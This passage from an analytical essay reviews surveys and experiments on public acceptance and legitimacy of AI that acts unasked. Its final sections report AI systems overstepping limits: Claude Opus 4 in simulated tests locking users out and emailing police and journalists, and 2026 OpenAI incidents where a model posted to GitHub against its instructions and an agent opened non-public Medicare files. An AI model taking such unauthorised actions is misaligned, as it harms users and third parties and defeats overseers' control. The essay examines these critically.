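People also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. The attraction result seems to contradict the dating ads. According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues suggest this may be because Logg's participants were deciding about other people, whereas most research on aversion asks people to decide for themselves. This fits the experiments on medical AI, in which resistance disappeared when participants chose care for somebody else.

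The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign of aversion. In March 2025, 349 people in Britain judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, earning 50p for each correct judgment. Some read that the answers came from human economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and some were not told the source. The questions were either objective, with a clear mathematical answer, or subjective, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis.

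Antoniou scored each participant from −5, for calling all five answers wrong, to +5, for calling all five right. Scores were 0.26 points higher on the subjective questions, and 0.12 points lower on the objective ones, when identical answers were credited to economists rather than chatbots. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate aversion, since a human advantage of up to about 0.9 points on the subjective questions would also fit the data. A question about rent freezes also isn't subjective in the way romance is, because Antoniou counted the view of most academic economists as the correct answer. People who judge a chatbot's answer fairly may still refuse to let it make a decision. Antoniou suggests they may fear regretting the choice if it turns out badly.

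*In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when researchers offer them a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in varied settings. Many switch to the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many others don't. Even if people did generally dislike algorithms, that would lower acceptance in every field, so it couldn't explain why acceptance differs so much between weather forecasting and matchmaking.

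### Five moral qualities

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of uses. It surveyed 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI. The sample, recruited online, matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 of the uses, so about 70 people judged each one. For each use, participants ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

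The table shows seven of the uses, with the average rating and the percentage of people who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 | 64 |
| Flying passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 | 93 | 24 | 24 | 58 | 51 |
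| Choosing your thesis topic for you | 2.99 | 39 | 33 | 61 | 13 | 54 |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 38 |
| Trading stocks on your behalf | 4.00 | 78 | 42 | 15 | 11 | 28 |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42 | 57 | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| Managing groceries and ordering them automatically | 5.74 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 6 | 20 |

Automatic grocery orders came third out of all 100 uses, although the AI places them without a separate request for each one. This suggests that people don't object to automatic action as such. But a person who sets up such a system has authorised its orders in advance, so the rating doesn't show how people would feel about groceries they never agreed to.

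The same share of people, 94%, called a driverless car and an AI decision on nuclear launch risky, yet the car scored 2.1 points higher for acceptance. This may be partly because a ticked box shows only that someone sees a risk, not how large it is. A nuclear war may kill millions of people, compared with a few in a car crash.

Eriksson and colleagues used regression to combine the five qualities into a prediction. For uses by organisations, which include nuclear launch, the equation is:

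*Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability − 2.27 × dishonesty*

Each quality is the share of people who ticked it, so 94% becomes 0.94. For nuclear launch, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Start at 5.92, the predicted rating for a use with no ticks at all.
2. Subtract 1.54 for risk (1.64 × 0.94), which leaves 4.38.
3. Add 0.08 for benefit (1.05 × 0.08), which gives 4.46.
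4. Subtract 1.62 for unnaturalness (2.62 × 0.62), which leaves 2.84.
5. Subtract 0.63 for reduced accountability (0.99 × 0.64), which leaves about 2.2.
6. Subtract 0.86 for dishonesty (2.27 × 0.38), which leaves 1.34.

The actual average was 1.31. The match is less impressive than it looks, because nuclear launch was one of the 40 uses the researchers fitted the equation to.

A separate equation for personal uses, which include the driverless car, predicts 3.35 for the car, close to the actual 3.43. Perceived benefit has the largest weight, at 2.72, while reduced accountability has a weight of only 0.11.

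For a fairer test, Eriksson and colleagues left out one use at a time, fitted a single equation to the other 99, and used it to predict the omitted use's rating. These predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% when the equation included only risk and benefit.

Brauner and colleagues (2025), whose work Eriksson and colleagues summarise, found that risk and benefit explained nearly all the variation in how valuable people in Germany considered 71 AI scenarios, and that benefit mattered more. But they didn't ask how acceptable the scenarios were. Judgments of value are close to judgments of benefit, so they should be easier to predict from benefit than judgments of acceptability are. People can see value in something and still think it wrong, for instance because it deceives someone.

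### Why the figure falls from 91.4% to 46.6%

Oddly, 38% of people called an AI decision on nuclear launch dishonest, though nothing in the description involves deceiving anyone. Some people may tick every bad quality for a use they dislike. If so, their answers seem to predict their disapproval but are a result of it.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that for every use, 60% of people who find it unacceptable call it dishonest, as do 10% of those who find it acceptable. Then 55% of people would call a use dishonest if 90% rejected it, compared with 15% if only 10% rejected it. Dishonesty would seem to predict acceptability perfectly, even though neither supporters nor opponents see one use as more dishonest than the other.

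Eriksson and colleagues therefore ran a stricter check. For each use, they calculated the tick rates separately for people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, then gave the two groups equal weight. Both uses in the example would then score 35% for dishonesty, and the false link would disappear. In the real data, the five qualities still accounted for 46.6% of the variation in acceptability.

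This check is probably too strict. About 70 people judged each use, and only a handful of them can have supported letting an AI launch nuclear bombs, so the supporters' average for that use is mostly noise, which makes predictions less accurate. If a use has many supporters because its benefit is obvious, giving supporters and opponents equal weight also hides part of that benefit's effect on support. The true figure could well be higher than 46.6%, but there is no way to tell from the survey how much higher.

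Supporters and opponents mostly agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but hardly agreed on which were more beneficial (0.20). Yet benefit has more weight than any other quality for personal uses. Some of that weight may come from people calling a use beneficial because they already like it.

Averages are also much easier to predict than individual opinions, because averaging 70 answers cancels out most of the disagreement between people. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The equation could predict quite well how people would rate a driverless car on average in a survey, but not whether a particular person would accept one.

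Even if the five qualities predict acceptance well, that doesn't prove they cause it. The researchers measured the qualities but didn't vary them, and a use that seems unnatural may also be unfamiliar or impossible to undo, which could be why people reject it. An experiment could describe the same driverless taxi to everyone but tell only half of them that the company must publish and pay for every error. If that half accepted the taxi more, accountability would be a cause of acceptance.

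### Algorithms that weigh people's interests

People object more to an algorithm when its decision has moral weight. One reason is that they expect it to pursue a measured outcome regardless of anything else, which Dietvorst and Bartels call maximisation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. Dietvorst and Bartels asked participants about seven decisions by a health insurer, from which customers receive its advertisements to whether it pays for a prescribed medicine. On a five-point scale, participants rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than an employee to maximise.

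Another 706 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to leave the insurer if an algorithm took over one of these decisions. The average was 1.81 for advertising and 3.38 for prescriptions. Ratings were higher for decisions that people connected more strongly to their moral convictions (a correlation of 0.93 across the seven decisions). All seven decisions belong to one insurer, so acceptance can vary a great deal within a single field.

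Seeing a decision as a moral matter is different from seeing it as important. In a further study, 405 people chose between a human and an equally accurate algorithm for six kinds of decision, such as who gets shop coupons and whom a helicopter rescues first from a flood. People who saw a decision as more of a moral matter preferred the human more strongly. The decision's perceived importance made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for moral conviction and the kind of decision.

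In the last experiment, the insurer hired either a new employee or an algorithm to decide on prescriptions. The average likelihood of leaving was 2.10 for the employee and 2.91 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.81. Other participants read that the new decision maker would be trained to maximise measured outcomes. Their averages were 2.66 and 3.08, so the gap fell to 0.42. People's expectation that algorithms maximise such outcomes may therefore explain about half of the extra objection to the algorithm. It may explain more if, as Dietvorst and Bartels suggest, people expect an employee to keep some moral rules in mind even after such training.

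The description did not specify which outcomes the insurer would maximise. Some participants may have assumed it would maximise profit, and objected to that goal rather than to maximising itself.

A self-driving car may have to put either its passenger or a pedestrian at greater risk. Proving a theorem doesn't require trading one person's interests against another's, which is another reason to expect people to accept AI in mathematics.

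### Competence and benevolence

A person can believe an AI is very capable and still doubt that it will act in her interest. Trust researchers distinguish between competence, which is belief in someone's ability, and benevolence, which is belief in their good intentions. Doubts about an AI's benevolence may be doubts about the company behind it.

Castelo and colleagues found that people credit algorithms with logic but not with emotion or intuition. This is a doubt about competence rather than benevolence. Good dating advice, for example, requires understanding feelings, but someone can understand feelings without meaning well, as a confidence trickster may.

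Eriksson and colleagues did not measure benevolence in their survey either. They asked whether a use creates "benefit to someone", but not to whom. People gave fairly similar answers about replacing a human worker with a more efficient AI (63% saw a benefit and 35% a risk) and about using AI in drug discovery (57% and 42%). Yet replacing the worker scored 3.68 for acceptability, while drug discovery scored 4.89.

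Differences in dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability explain most of this gap, but the equation still overestimates the rating for replacing a worker by about 0.4 points. One reason may be that no tick box covered who would lose. A single bad prediction is weak evidence, but the weights also suggest that who benefits matters. Benefit had a much smaller weight in organisations' uses (1.05) than in personal ones (2.72), perhaps because the user usually gets the benefit of a personal use, while an organisation may keep the benefit for itself.

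Perceived purpose may also explain a large difference between two surveys about weapons. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, letting an AI make decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles scored 1.34 out of 7. In the nine-country survey described in Autonomous weapons and cyber defence, Americans gave an average of 4.31 out of 7 to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The surveys had different samples, and one asked what was acceptable while the other asked what was appropriate, but these differences hardly seem enough to produce a gap of three points. The nine-country survey mentioned defence and an enemy, whereas the question in the Eriksson survey gave no reason for the launch.

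### Does experience raise acceptance?

People with more experience of AI accept more uses of it. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, the correlation between experience and acceptance was 0.22, so experience accounts for only about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. For nearly every use, people who had experience of it found it more acceptable than people who had none. They saw more benefit and less risk in it, and differences in the five qualities statistically accounted for 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

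Experience and acceptance were much more strongly linked across uses than across people. Uses that the public had more experience with were also more acceptable on average, with correlations of about 0.7. But acceptance may lead to experience instead, as with rides in driverless cars, and companies presumably prefer to sell products that customers will tolerate.

In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell while AI was spreading. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 1,488 after its release, in the summer of 2023, with quotas to match the population. Acceptance fell in four of seven decision-making scenarios. The share of respondents who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

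Overall acceptance of AI can fall as more people use it, even with the finding that experienced people are more accepting. Suppose that 10% of people use AI, and that 60% of users and 40% of non-users accept it in hospitals. Overall acceptance is then 42%. A year later, half the population uses AI, but alarming news has lowered acceptance by ten points in both groups, to 50% and 30%. Users are still 20 points more accepting than non-users, but overall acceptance has fallen to 40%.

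The spread of chatbots may not have caused the fall in acceptance in Switzerland. Swiss newspapers and politicians were also paying AI far more attention by 2023, and other events may have played a part. Using ChatGPT to write emails also gives people little experience of AI that makes important decisions. Baumann and colleagues found that gaps in acceptance by education, language and gender had widened, so the average change does not apply equally to every group. Their second survey is more than three years old. In the United States, concern about AI has stayed about level since then while chatbot use has grown.

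What people experience with AI probably matters more than how much experience they have. An uneventful robotaxi ride and a car that brakes for no reason both count as experience, but work by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that the unnecessary braking would lower trust. If so, acceptance will rise with use in fields where people rarely see AI fail, and may fall where its mistakes are obvious. An AI that acts unasked may be at a disadvantage, because each unwanted action is a mistake that people notice.

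### Driving and mathematics compared

The evidence suggests comparing fields on five questions: whether people can check the AI's work before it takes effect, whether they can undo a mistake, who bears the harm, what people think the AI is for, and who is accountable. The table applies these questions to driving and mathematics. "Measured" means the entry comes from a survey or from recorded events. "Inferred" means it follows from how the technology works or from what individual critics have said. The accountability figure comes from Eriksson and colleagues, and the rest of the evidence is in the sections "Self-driving cars and automatic braking" and "AI that chooses and proves mathematical results".

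| Factor | Driving | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkability | Inferred: a passenger can't check a manoeuvre before the car makes it | Measured: about 42% of OpenAI's main results had a formal version that software can check |
| Reversibility | Inferred: nobody can undo a death or a serious injury | Measured: OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Inferred: readers can't get their time back |
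| Who bears the harm | Measured: crashes injure pedestrians as well as passengers, and only 22% of people are comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car | Inferred: referees, students, and researchers who lose credit |
| Perceived purpose | Inferred: people see an emergency brake as protection, and a robotaxi as a service that also makes money | Inferred: some mathematicians see OpenAI's releases as publicity, but nobody has surveyed the public |
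| Accountability | Measured: 38% think a driverless car reduces accountability | Inferred: OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of its proofs, but not for taking other people's ideas |

Even the measured entries in the table only describe driving and mathematics, and don't show how much each factor affects acceptance. For example, nobody appears to have varied checkability in both fields and compared people's reactions. The table therefore gives reasons people might accept AI more readily in mathematics, but it isn't evidence that they do.

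There is almost no evidence on how the public would react to an AI that chose its own mathematical problems. The nearest item in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, about letting an AI choose your thesis topic, scored only 2.99. But 61% called that dishonest and 39% called it risky, so people were probably objecting to students avoiding their own work. That objection wouldn't apply to a company that openly said its AI had picked the problem.

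These factors can also vary within a field. A proof that showed how to quickly break the encryption that protects bank accounts would be easy to check, but nobody could take it back once it was published, and it would harm people who had never heard of it. A driverless tractor in a fenced field endangers almost nobody except the farmer who bought it. Someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi could, without contradiction, accept the tractor and want the proof kept secret.

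## Whether public acceptance makes unrequested action legitimate

Knowing exactly which uses of AI people will accept wouldn't settle whether an AI is entitled to act unasked. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. Public opinion supported the states that banned such marriages, but few people today would say that this made the bans right. A survey can establish legitimacy only in the descriptive sense, meaning that people believe an actor is entitled to act. Whether the actor is entitled to act is a normative question, and answering it takes an argument as well as data.

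### Approval and fair procedure

The most widely used definition of legitimacy is descriptive. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. Suchman distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, moral legitimacy from approval, and cognitive legitimacy from taking a practice for granted. An email program's spam filter probably has all three. It saves users time, hardly anyone thinks it wrong to hide unsolicited advertisements, and most people no longer notice that the filter acts without being asked. But people may take a practice for granted because they have never thought about it, which makes this form of legitimacy poor evidence that the practice is right.

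The psychologist Tom Tyler uses a narrower definition, in which an authority is legitimate if people feel obliged to follow its decisions even when they gain nothing by it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, he found that people's views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. A fair procedure includes a chance to give one's side of the story. An AI that acts unasked usually removes that chance, at least until afterwards, as when a bank blocks a payment before the customer can explain it.

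### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested whether Tyler's theory holds for algorithms that companies use. They ran nine vignette surveys, each with about 400 to 500 American participants from an online marketplace for small jobs. The algorithms chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, picked job applicants or decided which insurance claims to pay. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to 100. When the vignette gave no details beyond the decision itself, ratings were 47 points lower for hiring and insurance than for advertisements and songs.

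Other versions also varied the outcome, the data and the safeguards. The table shows the average ratings by whether the person in the vignette got a good outcome (such as a job) or a bad one.

| Version | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard mentioned | 33 | −4 |
| The person can appeal to a review board | 36 | 18 |
| The algorithm partly used the person's race | −34 | −44 |
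| The algorithm partly used race, and the person can appeal | −25 | −33 |

Bad outcomes seemed more legitimate when people had a right to appeal, as Tyler's theory predicts. But the figures with and without an appeal come from separate surveys, run over four months, so differences between the participants may explain some of the 22-point gain. Two surveys varied both outcomes and safeguards. In one, a right to appeal raised perceived legitimacy by only 8 points more than a notice that a computer had made the decision. In the other, where some algorithms used race or the day of the week, the effects of an appeal and a notice did not clearly differ, and no safeguard made an algorithm that used race seem legitimate.

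Perceived legitimacy doesn't establish actual legitimacy. An algorithm follows the same procedure whether it hires an applicant or rejects her, yet a good outcome raised the average rating by 37 points. The ratings must therefore partly measure how much people like the result, and a good result for one applicant doesn't give a company the right to use an algorithm. Martin and Waldman claim only to have measured perceptions, and they don't argue that any safeguard makes such algorithms legitimate in a democracy.

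The same two researchers did a similar study of decisions by public bodies, in which 294 people rated algorithms and 305 rated human decision-makers. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) reports an average rating of 2 for an algorithm that chose which potholes to fix and −13 for one that decided on parole. Every vignette mentioned an error rate of between 10% and 50%, which probably lowered all the ratings. Each rise of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered the rating by 11 points for an algorithm and 15 for a human decision-maker, so people were slightly more forgiving of errors by algorithms.

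Human oversight made a large difference in this study. Algorithms averaged 9 when a professional oversaw them, −4 when the public body only notified citizens, and −26 with neither. People who made the decisions without an algorithm averaged −9. For parole, algorithms with oversight averaged 19 points higher than those with only a notice, but for potholes the difference was only 2 points. In the study of companies, human oversight did no better than a notice. People may expect an overseer employed by a company to protect the company's interests, but neither study tested this.

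Using AI can also make officials seem less warm and less competent, which makes their decisions less acceptable. König and Arnesen (2025) found this in a vignette experiment with 4,569 Norwegians that described either a teacher who used AI to help assess students or a public servant who used it to divide money among schools. The effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with citizens directly.

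### Opinions after a day of discussion

Answers to a vignette are first reactions, and people may change their minds once they know more. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, tested this with a deliberative poll in Norway. Participants read about three possible uses of AI, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. The researchers asked 118 participants for their views before and after the event, and asked a comparison group of 89 people the same questions twice. The table shows average support from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), taken from the paper's supplement.

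| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Deciding which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Participants' support rose by almost a point for each use, while the comparison group's hardly changed. Parole remained the least popular use, but participants moved from mildly opposing it to mildly supporting it. An opinion that survives discussion and expert questioning is a better guide to policy than a first reaction. But only 207 of the 24,001 people randomly sampled took part, and 61% of them had higher education, compared with 37% of the whole sample. The researchers also asked about support for AI, and a person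 can support its use without thinking that the authorities are entitled to use it.

### From "people accept it" to "the AI may do it"

It is tempting to conclude from such results that an AI may act on its own initiative wherever the public accepts AI. Applied to benefit fraud, the argument would go like this:

1. Most people accept AI in the search for benefit fraud.
2. If most people accept something that an AI does, the AI may do it.
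3. An AI that starts investigating claimants and stopping their payments unasked is doing something that most people accept.
4. Therefore the AI may investigate claimants and stop their payments unasked.

The claim about public opinion is sound, since 70% of Americans told Pew that AI should play at least a small role in the search for fraud. The inference from majority acceptance to permission is much weaker, because a majority can wrong a minority, as it did with the marriage bans. A defender could repair the inference by requiring that the majority has thought the matter through and that the AI violates nobody's rights. The argument would still fail, because people who accept AI in the search for fraud haven't accepted everything it might do there on its own initiative.

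Survey wording shows this gap. Apart from questions about how to treat AI, nearly all the items in the survey of 100 uses by Eriksson and colleagues concern "using", "allowing" or "relying on" AI, or use similar wording. The researchers describe their subject as human decisions about AI. Someone who rates "using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits" is judging a government agency that has chosen a purpose for the AI. Voters can remove the politicians in charge of that agency, and courts can overrule it. The question doesn't cover an AI that the agency installed to answer claimants' questions but that then began investigating the claimants.

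The experiments on legitimacy also didn't cover an AI that had found a new task for itself. The Norwegian poll was about authorities "opening up" the use of AI, and in both American studies a company or public body had already given the algorithm its task.

One objection is that no AI chooses its work entirely on its own, since a person always installed it. That is true, so the more precise question is whether that person permitted the AI to start this kind of action and had the right to permit it.

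### Permission in advance

Standing authorisation is a much better argument for unrequested action than an opinion poll. A traveller has the right to rebook her own flight, so an assistant she has told to replace cancelled flights may buy a ticket whatever the public thinks of AI in travel. A patient who agrees to an implanted defibrillator authorises its shocks in the same way (Diagnosis, treatment and implanted devices). Governments can also give permission on behalf of a whole population, as the American regulator did when it required automatic emergency braking in new cars (Self-driving cars and automatic braking).

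But permission covers only the actions that the person had in mind or would clearly have included. Suppose the airline delays the traveller's flight by nine hours instead of cancelling it. She would probably like a new ticket, but her rule doesn't cover delays. If the assistant may act on its guess about what she wants, that guess determines what it may do, and her rule barely limits it. OpenAI addressed this problem in September 2025 in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Agents must keep to an agreed scope, which covers things like acceptable side effects and spending, and must stop at a set time unless somebody renews the permission.

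The law sometimes lets people act for others without permission. Under the German Civil Code, someone who sees water pouring out of an absent neighbour's house may have the pipe repaired and claim the cost, provided that the repair is in the neighbour's interest and she would presumably have wanted it. The helper must tell her as soon as possible and, unless waiting would be dangerous, leave the decision to her. This seems a sensible rule for AI too, but it would excuse very little beyond emergencies such as an imminent crash. Unlike the helper, whose neighbour may be on a long flight, an assistant on someone's phone can usually ask its user within seconds.

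#### People who never agreed

Nobody can give away a right that belongs to someone else. A user can let an agent read her inbox, but she can't authorise it to publish her friends' secrets that are in there. Laws can bind people who never agreed individually, which is how automatic emergency braking can be legitimate even for the driver behind. In a democracy, though, those people had a vote, and they can complain to a regulator or a court.

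Lawmakers can also be wrong about what the affected people want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in decisions on welfare benefits. People who received benefits were more sceptical of such AI than people who didn't. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when the researchers rewarded them for guessing accurately. A majority could therefore vote for AI in the welfare system because it mistakenly believed that recipients trusted it. To avoid this, a government would have to consult recipients separately instead of relying on a national average.

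#### Undoing the action and answering for it

A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can usually release it the next morning, which makes its standing authorisation easier to justify. If an agent has sent a false accusation to a newspaper, an apology won't make readers forget it. An appeal does little good by then, however much the right to appeal improves people's ratings in an experiment. People can accept irreversible risks for themselves, as patients with defibrillators do, but they have much less right to accept them for others.

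Someone must also be accountable for any harm the AI causes. Reduced accountability makes organisations' uses of AI less acceptable to the public (Why acceptance differs between fields), but it would be a problem even if the public didn't mind, because victims would have no one to claim compensation from. In 2024 Air Canada in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

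That case was simple because the airline ran the chatbot on its own website. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a user told an agent to "look after my finances" and the agent was one company's app built on another company's model. If the agent emptied a joint account whose other holder had never agreed to the arrangement, the user could blame the app, the app's maker could blame the model, and the model's developer could blame the user's vague instruction. A standing authorisation that affects other people should specify in advance whether the user, the app's maker or the model's developer will compensate them.

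### When Claude reported its users

Perhaps an AI needs no permission if its purpose is good enough. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a hard case. Its system card, a document about the model's training and safety tests, describes tests in which the model faced invented situations where its users seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. The system card, as quoted by VentureBeat, reports that the model would "frequently take very bold action" if it had access to a command line, which lets a program control a computer through typed commands, and an instruction such as "take initiative". It locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one test, it found signs that a drug company had falsified trial results and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration. The emails reached nobody, because the situation was simulated. Earlier models had done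 such things too, but less readily.

Many AI developers and users were outraged. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behaviour a massive betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whose social media post had started much of the argument, replied that this was not a product feature and didn't happen in normal use.

Other commentators were more favourable. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, praised Anthropic for looking for troubling behaviour and publishing what it found, which he thought other companies failed to do. Willison wrote that the model would "actively snitch on you", but only if you told it to take initiative and then behaved atrociously. Praising a company for disclosing a behaviour does not mean approving of the behaviour. All these people also follow AI closely, so their reactions are weak evidence of what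 the wider public thinks.

An instruction to take initiative looks like a very vague standing authorisation. An office manager who gives an AI assistant this instruction probably wants it to chase unpaid invoices without being reminded, but she almost certainly isn't agreeing in advance that it may report her to the police.

There is still a serious argument for letting an AI report such crimes. If a company fakes its trial results, patients who never agreed to that risk may die. A criminal is unlikely to authorise an AI to report him, so always requiring the user's permission would protect the guilty. Many people would admire an employee who sent the same email.

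The main argument against unrequested reporting is that the AI may be mistaken. According to BGR, the system card says such reporting might be appropriate in theory but could involve errors. An agent may see only part of the evidence, or a user may have deliberately misled it. Even a very accurate agent could make many false accusations, because serious crime is rare. Suppose an agent does 100,000 jobs for companies, and ten of them involve fraud. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly suspects fraud in one of every thousand honest jobs, it will send nine correct reports and about 100 false ones, so more than 90% of its reports will accuse innocent people.

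Human employees make mistakes too, but they can ask a colleague about a strange spreadsheet, and they have to answer questions about what they saw. They may also lose their jobs for reporting an employer, so most will want to be fairly sure before they do. An AI has no such reason to hesitate, and copies of the same model may misread similar spreadsheets at hundreds of companies.

An AI can also take milder steps than contacting outsiders, such as telling the user its concerns or refusing to continue. The public may well accept refusal. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, respondents rated the acceptability of forcing a personal AI to perform tasks it was programmed to refuse at only 2.64 out of 7. However, 56% called this risky, so some may have been thinking of dangerous tasks. Refusing doesn't stop a determined criminal, who can do the work himself, but a mistaken refusal does far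 less damage than a mistaken report to the police.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, takes roughly this position. It says that reporting severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle once Claude has exhausted other options, but it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now. The reasons it gives are that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no system for handling reports from an AI. More accurate models would weaken the first two reasons, but somebody would still have to set up an office to receive such reports, check them and protect people they wrongly accuse.

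### Two OpenAI incidents in 2026

In 2026 an OpenAI research model posted to GitHub, a website where programmers publish and share code, although its instructions forbade this. Posting code there is an ordinary part of software work, and many people already use AI agents for such work. But even if a survey found wide acceptance of AI in programming, that general approval wouldn't cancel OpenAI's specific instruction. Oh and colleagues found that breaking such an instruction can damage trust even when the work itself is good.

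In another incident that year, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI could have allowed its model to post its own code on GitHub, but it had no right to let an agent into Medicare's files. Only the people responsible for the portal could give it access, within the limits of Australian law. Even if the files were easy to open, that didn't give the agent permission to open them. Nor would it have permission if most Australians welcomed AI in health care, since they can welcome it in hospitals and still expect Medicare to decide who reads its files.

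The two incidents also call for different responses. If the GitHub post exposed only OpenAI's own work, the company can largely handle it internally by removing the post and tightening its controls. The Medicare incident needs an investigation by Australian officials with access to the portal's own records. They shouldn't have to rely on OpenAI to tell them which files its agent opened, because a company has an interest in playing down its mistake. Californian regulators faced this problem with Cruise after its 2023 accident.
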